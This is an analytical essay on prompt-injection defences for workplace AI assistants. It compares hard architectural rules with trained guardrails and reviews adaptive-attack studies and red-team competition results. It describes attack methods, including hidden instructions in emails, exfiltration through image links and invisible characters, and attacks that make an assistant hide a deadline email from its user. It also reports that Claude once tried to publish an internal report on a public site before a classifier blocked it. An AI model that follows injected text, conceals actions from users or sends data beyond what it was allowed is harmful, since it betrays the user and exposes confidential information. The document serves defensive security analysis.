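The Decoder rejects the comparison between prompt injection and scams on which much of OpenAI's argument rests. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. Companies can train people to recognise scams, but users can't repair a model, so OpenAI has to find a solution. The outlet argues that by equating the two, OpenAI shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

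The point about causes is fair, particularly for crude injections that no person would obey. It fits the reorganisation email less well, because that attack relied on a false claim of authority that might also have fooled a new employee. As with the refund email in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example, separating instructions from data would not have settled whether to believe the claim. A company can also limit the damage without settling the cause, since a cap on refunds works equally well whether a clerk or a model made the mistake.

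The charge about responsibility is harder to dismiss. OpenAI partly answered it in a March 2026 post that advised developers to build systems that remain safe when someone misleads the agent. But the previous December, it had also advised users to stay logged out of websites where possible, give narrow instructions and review confirmation requests carefully. That advice is sensible for someone who has chosen to try a browser agent, but it helps Ines much less, because her employer chose the assistant and she can't see the hidden text. If a vendor counts employees' vigilance as one of its layers, it is relying on people who often can't see any sign of an attack.

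The Decoder also concluded that companies would struggle to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents until someone fundamentally solves the flaw. Seven months later, its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests of its new model. Anthropic credits better training, detectors and action checks rather than a way of separating instructions from data, and still calls prompt injection a moving target. If the results hold up outside the company's own tests, they support the developers' central claim that the risk can fall a long way while the underlying flaw remains.

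## The view that rules enforced outside the model can close the gap

Some researchers assume that an attacker's text will sooner or later control the model, so they design the surrounding software to prevent a controlled model from leaking anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper applies this principle to the assistant's answers, including any links, as well as to its tools.

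Willison (2025), in a commentary that shares the paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, treats everything a model writes after reading possibly malicious text as tainted, as if the attacker had chosen both the words and the tool calls. In the developers' own tests, attacks succeed much less often than this assumes, but a designer who adopts the assumption doesn't need to know the success rate.

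David C also wants deterministic safeguards and refers developers to Beurer-Kellner's paper, but he expects some risk to remain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, but they argue that an assistant built for a defined task can. If the assistant that reads Ines's mail has no connection to the price list, a supplier's email can't extract the prices through it, however the email is worded. That guarantee covers one leak from one assistant, and it holds only if the software works as designed.

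Microsoft and OpenAI use hard rules as a backstop, whereas here the rules have to be enough even if the model resists nothing.

### Simple rules

David C approvingly quotes a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in a discussion on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A supplier can't open Ines's files, so an assistant reading the supplier's email can't open them either. This removes the confused deputy, because the assistant no longer has privileges that the supplier lacks.

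However, withdrawing the assistant's access to files comes too late if it opens the price list before the email, because the prices are already in its context. The software would have to clear the context before the model reads the email, or block every exit channel from then on.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice. Within one session, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse injections.

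Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, or run it somewhere that contains no sensitive data. The developer can instead let it read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

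These properties closely resemble Willison's three conditions for a leak, except that Meta also counts changing things, such as deleting a file. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition because his own test covers only data theft, and he called the rule the best practical advice available. In a later update, he objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. Meta's definitions partly address this objection, because an agent without access to sensitive systems should have nothing important to change.

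An agent may also switch properties during a session. It could research something on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that regained web access would have all three properties at once.

Least privilege is an older rule that gives each program only the access its task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would limit an agent to what its user can see, then cut that access as far as possible. They would also replace powerful tools with weaker ones. For example, the standard command for finding files on many computers can also run code on the files it finds, so they would give an agent a tool that only searches. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

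Finally, a closed list of outgoing addresses limits where an assistant can send data. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. OpenAI goes further with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT then browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI disables some features entirely because it can't give strong guarantees for them. Willison (2026) reported in June that the setting was becoming available to personal and some business accounts, and he liked the design. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* quotes the company as saying the mode is for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, not for everyone.

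### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an assistant so that an attacker's text has little or no influence over its actions.

The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. The model receives the user's request and picks from a fixed list of actions. A customer service bot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The results of an action are never passed back to the model, so instructions hidden in retrieved data can't reach it. But programmers have to write every action in advance, and the model can't summarise or compare the data that the actions retrieve.

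In plan-then-execute, the model commits to its tool calls before it reads any of their results. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email her boss. An attacker who plants instructions in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but can change what the email says. The protection also depends on which tools the plan includes. If the assistant has planned to search for files and move them, an injection could make it look for confidential files and copy them to a public network drive.

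In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document. The copy has no dangerous tools, and the software accepts only a restricted answer from it, such as yes or no. For example, when the assistant is asked to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, each copy decides whether its file is an invoice, and the assistant sends the files marked yes. A malicious file can get itself marked as an invoice, but it can't affect how the assistant treats other files. It also can't add a recipient, as long as the model that writes the email doesn't read the files' contents.

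Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. When a task involves such text, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label. The privileged model can use the label to have the software display or send the output without seeing it. Instructions in an email therefore can't make the assistant call a tool, but they can still corrupt the stored text.

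Code-then-execute takes this further. The model writes a short program for the whole task before any untrusted data comes in, and the program calls the tools and the quarantined models. In the schedule example, the program would read the calendar, have a quarantined model tidy up the entries and email the result to the boss. An attacker can't change the program, but can again change the text of the email. CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, also tracks where each piece of data in such a program came from.

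The sixth pattern, context minimisation, defends against attacks in the user's own request. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's bot into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the request before the model writes its reply, so the customer's persuasive wording can't influence the price it quotes.

The other patterns mostly depend on the request being trustworthy, which leaves a gap for workplace assistants. In the SearchLeak and RovoBlast attacks, a link delivered the attacker's text as though the employee had typed it. A planning model would have drawn up the attacker's plan, and the software would have carried it out. Context minimisation wouldn't have helped much either, because the attacker's text would already have determined the search. Vendors have to fix such links separately.

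A restricted format can also leave an attacker more room than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing a coding agent outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether an inventive attacker could fit a harmful instruction into a name that short. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough.

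### One assistant under each rule

Suppose Ines's assistant summarises mail from outside, searches the company's files and sends replies, and its app displays links and images. Every Monday she asks it to go through the suppliers' mail, compare their offers with the confidential price list and answer routine questions. Without any rules, the hinge supplier could get his rivals' prices in a reply or through the address of an image the app displays.

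| Rule | What Ines can no longer do | What a malicious email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege drop | Have the assistant consult internal files while it handles outside mail | Distort the summary |
| Rule of Two, trusted senders only | Get summaries of mail from anyone the company hasn't approved | Nothing, unless it comes from an approved account |
| Rule of Two, no private data | Ask about internal files or other confidential mail | Distort the summary |
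| Rule of Two, nothing goes out without approval | Let the assistant reply by itself, or see outside images | Distort the summary, or hide something in a draft that she approves |
| Least privilege, delivery files only | Ask how an offer compares with the price list | Extract delivery files |
| Closed list of addresses | Open links or see images from unlisted sites | Send data to a listed address |
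| Action selector | Get a summary at all, since the assistant can only open or sort messages | Nothing through the model |
| Plan-then-execute | Tell the assistant to do whatever the emails require | Change the content of a planned reply |
| Map-reduce | Learn anything that has no field in the form, such as a warning about a strike | Enter false values about itself |
| Dual LLM or code-then-execute | Have the planning model react to what an email says | Distort the summary, or put prices in a reply if the quarantined model has them |
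| Context minimisation | Get an answer that responds to her exact wording | Almost everything it could do before, since the software deletes her words and keeps the supplier's |

The supplier is a business partner, so his address may well be on the closed list. If it is, the rule would stop the assistant from sending the prices to strangers but would still let it send them to the supplier, who is the person who wants them.

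Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse a similar mail and calendar assistant. They think planning ahead would have little downside in most cases, because an outsider's text should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. That seems right for Ines's summary and comparison, but it is less convincing for the routine questions, because the assistant can't know which file to search until it has read the question. A plan could leave the search terms open until then, but the supplier would in effect be choosing them. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden instruction could exploit this weakness by making the assistant look up further secrets and put them into its reply as invisible characters.

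A combination of rules would protect the prices and still let the assistant do much of Ines's Monday work. One quarantined model summarises each supplier's mail, with no access to files or to other suppliers' mail. Another model looks up the prices and has no access to the mail. The app shows both results side by side as plain text, and Ines writes the replies herself. Nothing a supplier writes can then make the assistant send him the prices. But Ines has to do the comparison, which may have been the main reason she wanted an assistant.

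### Whether people can approve what the rules forbid

Meta lets an agent have all three properties if a person supervises it, so the rule is often only as reliable as that person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask permission before it runs a command, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

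Anthropic had a reason to publish these numbers, because its automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and the company was about to make it the default for many users. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Ines might be better at spotting a wrong recipient in an email than they were at spotting a problem in a line of code. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same decline in attention as "approval fatigue", and there is no obvious reason office workers would be immune.

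How the software asks for approval may matter a lot. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Their reasons may be unrelated to security, but they do seem to read the plans. This favours asking Ines once about a whole plan over asking her about each step.

A company could replace the person with Anthropic's classifier, which did far better in this test. But the classifier misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands, so it reduces the risk without providing the guarantee of a hard rule.

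The person also has to see what the action will do. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that coding agents write the summary that the user approves, so a compromised agent can describe something harmless while it runs something else. Weng proposes tying the approval to the action. That would help with a false description, but not with data hidden in a genuine one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user might approve an email that contains secrets in invisible characters.

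Supporters of hard rules can reply that this is a reason to require fewer approvals and to use software that removes invisible characters before anyone looks at a draft. Meta concedes that users may confirm actions without checking them, and wants developers to add other layers of defence. It presents the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

### Exceptions and trusted destinations

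Exceptions also weaken rules. Willison relays a case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, which could leak data when the user opened the emails. The exception probably looked harmless because the emails went only to the user.

Users also make their own exceptions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic describes the alternative, running the agent in a closed environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

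Johann Rehberger calls this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance", meaning the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares his worry because no prominent case of prompt injection had yet caused real economic harm. Without such losses, companies have little reason to keep an inconvenient rule.

Proponents can fairly say that the rule didn't fail in these cases, because someone had switched it off or allowed an exception to it. An administrator can prevent some of this by locking the settings for everyone. But a rule that makes the assistant much less useful is also a security problem, because it gives customers a reason to ask for exceptions.

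A trusted destination is also a kind of exception. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SearchLeak all sent data through domains that the vendor's list allowed. Data can also leak this way without a forgotten domain or faulty service. In Anthropic's example, a programmer's agent uploads code to a website where the company has a private store and anyone can open a public one. The same upload can be routine or a leak, depending on which store receives it, and a list of permitted websites can't block one without blocking the other.

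This can happen without an attacker. Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A closed list of permitted sites would have let the report through if it had included that one.

The remedy is a narrower rule. Software can check the exact account or store that will receive the data, or it can block all live requests, as in Lockdown Mode. But narrow lists take more work to maintain.

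### A false answer that stays inside the company

None of these rules guarantees that the assistant's answer is true. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, warns that an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, which Meta classes as a less serious outcome.

The supplier's hidden text might make the assistant write in its summary that a rival has stopped making hinges, and Ines would order from the supplier instead. The assistant might also write that the supplier needs the current price list to process an order, and Ines might attach it herself. The price list would then leave the company even though every rule on the assistant had been enforced.

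Proponents can answer that the supplier could have told the same lie openly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this argument about an assistant that summarises product reviews. If a separate model reads each review, a malicious review can improve only its own product's rating, which a glowing fake review would do anyway. This is a good answer where the software keeps the sources apart, but it is weaker where one model merges them into one summary, because Ines then reads the supplier's claim about his rival as her assistant's finding. Naming the source of each statement would help her, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect people to ignore such references when checking them becomes tedious.

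### Defined tasks and general assistants

The strongest guarantees are for assistants with a narrow job, but vendors market Copilot, Gemini Enterprise and Rovo as assistants that can work across a company's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this conflict and advise organisations to prioritise assistants built for a particular application. Meta expects that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as background processes, where stopping to involve a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other models can eventually supervise these cases, but that would again make the protection probabilistic.

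Ines's company could replace its general assistant with one for mail and one for files. But Ines would still want to compare the offers with the price list, and the quickest way would be to copy the mail assistant's summary into the file assistant. If the supplier had planted an instruction in that summary, the file assistant would receive it as part of her own request.

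## Do guardrails hold when the attacker adapts to them?

A general assistant such as Ines's can't obey the strictest rules and still do all of her Monday work, so its safety depends partly on guardrails. Developers defend guardrails by citing tests in which few attacks succeed. David C expects attackers to get past such safeguards by rewording their attacks. They disagree largely about whether guardrails hold against an attacker who knows which safeguard is in place and keeps revising the attack.

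### Why a list of old attacks flatters a defence

The easiest way to test a guardrail is to run it against a fixed collection of known attacks and count the successes. Suppose the maker of a mail filter tries it on 500 malicious emails from the previous year, and it misses five. The maker can report an attack success rate of 1%. But the maker may have trained the filter on those emails or similar ones, and the people who wrote them were trying to fool older systems. The hinge supplier can write his own email, and if it fails, he can write another.

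In an adaptive test, the attacker can revise the attack after seeing how the assistant responds. The supplier, for example, could subscribe to the same assistant, fill a mailbox with invented prices and send himself emails, changing each one according to what the assistant did with the last. He would write to Ines only once he had an email that worked.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a claim of robustness is convincing only if the defence has survived attackers who adapt to it. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper draws on earlier research into image recognition, where an attacker changes a picture slightly so that a program mislabels it. Researchers kept publishing defences for these programs, and others kept breaking those defences with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think that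 tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago, because researchers reuse old attacks or run generic attack software without fitting it to the defence.

Their results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show that testing with only a fixed attack can be misleading. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant handles mail, calendars and chat while some of the text it retrieves contains malicious instructions. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but an adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. A company that had added a filter and run only the standard attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have wrongly credited the filter.

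Developers still test models against fixed attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test of the company's language model, Beam. A single attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 attempts on one set of tasks and 3.6% of 560 attempts on another. When the company added a short warning to the developer's instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. For three models from other developers, the success rate was 0.2% or less on both sets without the warning.

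Reflection AI cautions that these results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt. It also commissioned Gray Swan, a security firm, to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan ran Beam in different software, apparently without the warning, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Even so, the fixed test alone would give a very different impression of the model.

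### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close they came to success, and used the most promising ones to write the next. They did this in four ways. The first calculated from the model's internal numbers which changes to the text would help. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The third had a language model produce variations on earlier attempts and kept the best. The fourth used human attackers, more than 500 of whom competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

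The researchers picked the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defence and counted a defence as broken if any of them did. They also allowed a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most of them had reported rates near zero.

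The simplest defences, such as spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change only the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Its attacks often presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required. Repeating the task doesn't help against that, because the model treats the malicious action as part of the task.

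As Nasr and colleagues describe it, the version of spotlighting they tested was delimiting, which Hines and colleagues had advised against relying on. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the other versions, datamarking and encoding.

Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Another, StruQ, failed in every case the researchers tried. A third, Circuit Breakers, is meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded 100% of the time. (RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks, did little better at 96% to 98%.)

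According to Nasr and colleagues, image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training, though only to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's and Google's programmes are closer to this than to training on a set of attacks prepared in advance, because they keep attacking their own products and retraining on the attacks that succeed. Nasr and colleagues didn't test those programmes, so MetaSecAlign's failure doesn't show that the programmes fail too.

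Filters did slightly better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt. That is more information than an attacker would normally get from a proprietary filter, but anyone can run their own copy of an open one, such as PromptGuard, and read the score. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office notes, as Aim's EchoLeak email had.

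The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused them. The attacks always got past Data Sentinel. They succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Secrecy therefore gave MELON some protection, but a vendor can't count on keeping a widely used defence's design secret.

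### Added defences and the model underneath

The rates above don't show the large differences between models. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo. "Broken" means the search found at least one working attack within 800 tries, and "tasks" is the share of ordinary work the assistant completed when not under attack.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks | GPT-5 Mini, broken | GPT-5 Mini, tasks |
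|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with almost any of the defences, so a company's choice of model may matter more than its choice of filter.

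Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but spotlighting reduced the share of broken scenarios for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, without making the model worse at ordinary work. The researchers believe that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too. They have some reason to, because results varied a lot between runs and the search was run only once per scenario. Human attackers also succeeded, between them, in all 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both they and the search attempted, some of which used GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 69% of those, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%.

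The same experiment includes a small test of layering, in which the researchers put filters in front of MetaSecAlign, a model with a defence already trained into it. The search broke MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios without a filter. It still succeeded in 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard, so a second layer can help, as developers maintain. But adding PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%, and the other two filters made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate.

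When the search succeeded, it also broke these defences quickly. The median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the rates can't be compared directly. They still recommend filters as one part of a wider defence, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. They left out plan-then-execute designs, including CaMeL, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their study is therefore evidence against relying on guardrails alone, but it doesn't test the claims made for hard rules.

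It also doesn't cover a complete commercial product that combines a recent model, trained detectors, checks on actions and a security team that reacts to attacks. A vendor could fairly object that breaking the parts one by one, or in pairs, doesn't prove that the whole product would break.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

A public competition run by Gray Swan tested how well models resist injections with the vendors' filters switched off. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and assistants that use tools such as mail. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

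In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. One of the messages looks like an advertisement but contains the attacker's text. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

As that scenario shows, the competition was unusual in requiring concealment. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the assistant's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users mostly see the final answer and can't realistically inspect a long record of tool calls. Ordinary software usually checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the answer hid it.

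The published rates understate how often models did harm, because they count a harmful action only if it also met other criteria, including concealment. Concealment matters to a company that hopes its employees will notice an attack, but if Ines's assistant sends out the hinge prices, the supplier has them whether or not the assistant tells her. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but it met those criteria in only about 24% of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

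Dziemian and colleagues also found that, leaving out four scenarios from a trial round, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of new ways to succeed.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but with only 13 models a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the larger models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude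 that how a developer trains its models matters more than the models' general ability. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini in the AgentDojo results is consistent with this.

Some attacks from the competition also worked on other models. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who can break Opus 4.5 can therefore reuse the attack on other models. But attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A group of 63 nearly identical texts from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A mistake in a single product is unlikely to explain this, and Dziemian and colleagues take it as a reason to add protection outside the model.

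They describe their rates as an upper bound because participants had advantages that a real attacker often lacks. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The hinge supplier doesn't know what Ines will ask or what her assistant can do. The vendors' filters were also off, so the models had less protection than they would in many products.

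The rates are high for an attacker with ordinary knowledge of the victim, but calling them an upper bound is a little too strong. Participants varied widely in skill, and their failures count towards the rate, so a team of only experts might well do better. Each attack had just one turn, which rules out attacks that develop over a longer exchange. An attack that leaked data but left a trace also usually counted as a failure.

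### What developers report about newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition. Reflection AI lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with new results for frontier models. The most detailed figures on newer models come from system cards, the reports developers publish with a new model.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark for several companies' models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for coding with Opus 4.8 come from a later VentureBeat article. A dash in the table means the setting is unclear.

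| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extended thinking | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extended thinking | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with thinking | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
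| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with thinking | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | — | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | — | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | — | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | — | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | — | — | 0% |

All of these figures come from Anthropic, including those for its competitors' models. Gray Swan supplied the benchmark and, for coding with Opus 4.8, the automated attacker, so the testing was partly independent. But Anthropic decided which tests to publish, and no outside group has confirmed the browser result. Anthropic also proposed the public competition in which its models did best, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

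Taken at face value, the table supports the developers' claim that steady work lowers the risk. Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. But progress depends on what a developer does and doesn't come automatically with each new model. GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

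The safeguards in the table stopped about 70% of the single attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8 in coding. When attackers had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 operating a screen, the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes. The two tests also used different models and tasks, but the results are what you would expect if a safeguard stops most attacks and a persistent attacker eventually finds one it doesn't stop.

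An adaptive test measures how well a model resists a particular attacker, so a success rate of 0% doesn't carry over to a stronger attacker. This makes the rows hard to compare. In coding, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6, but 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. When models operated a screen, VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing gives a rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer models may be worse at resisting attacks, but it is equally possible that the attackers improved or the tests became harder.

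The same caution applies to the browser result for Opus 5 that The Decoder reported. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the browser agent will meet, attackers as good as Anthropic's testers might still succeed in about 2% of all scenarios, and better attackers might succeed in more. Part of Opus 5's improvement on the Gray Swan benchmark could come from familiarity with older attacks, if that benchmark is like the one Dziemian and colleagues built. They built theirs from attacks that had already succeeded in their competition, and they shared attack data with the developers concerned.

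OpenAI's main claim about its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is that it is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. A jailbreak comes from the user, so this doesn't establish how Astra would treat instructions in a stranger's email. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 are all newer than the models in the table, so the table doesn't show how they would perform.

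### Why the studies disagree less than their numbers

Nasr and colleagues report success rates above 90%, and the competition's highest rate was 8.5%. Most of the difference comes from what they counted.

The competition's headline rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, whereas Nasr and colleagues, in their automated search, counted a scenario as broken if any attempt worked. If attackers made 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeded once in each, the first measure would be 1% and the second 100%.

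Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results agree when success is counted by scenario. The competition's participants succeeded in only 8.5% of attempts on the model but broke it in every scenario. The automated search also broke it in every scenario, after a median of 13 tries. Nasr and colleagues' own human competition had a similar result. Between about 0% and 44% of submissions against the defended models succeeded, often only a few per cent, yet the participants beat every challenge.

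Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 span an even wider range. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports its results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which used attacks the outlet calls "very strong". The table combines those results with those from the competition.

| What was counted for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Competition attempts that met all the criteria, usually including concealment | 0.5% |
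| Competition attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden or not | About 2% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% |
| Benchmark attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Benchmark attacks, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Benchmark attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |

A salesperson could quote only the first row, or a critic only the last, and still be accurate. A rate means little unless the buyer also knows who attacked, how often, what they were trying to do and which safeguards were on. News coverage can also misdescribe a test. VentureBeat presents the three benchmark figures as coding results, but Anthropic's system card lists the Gray Swan benchmark under tool use, separately from coding.

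Differences in counting do not explain the whole gap. Attackers failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 competition scenarios despite about 12,000 attempts, whereas the search broke most of the added defences in nearly every case. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's training protects Opus 4.5 better than an extra filter or warning protects a weaker model. The concealment rule and how participants spread their efforts may also explain part of the gap.

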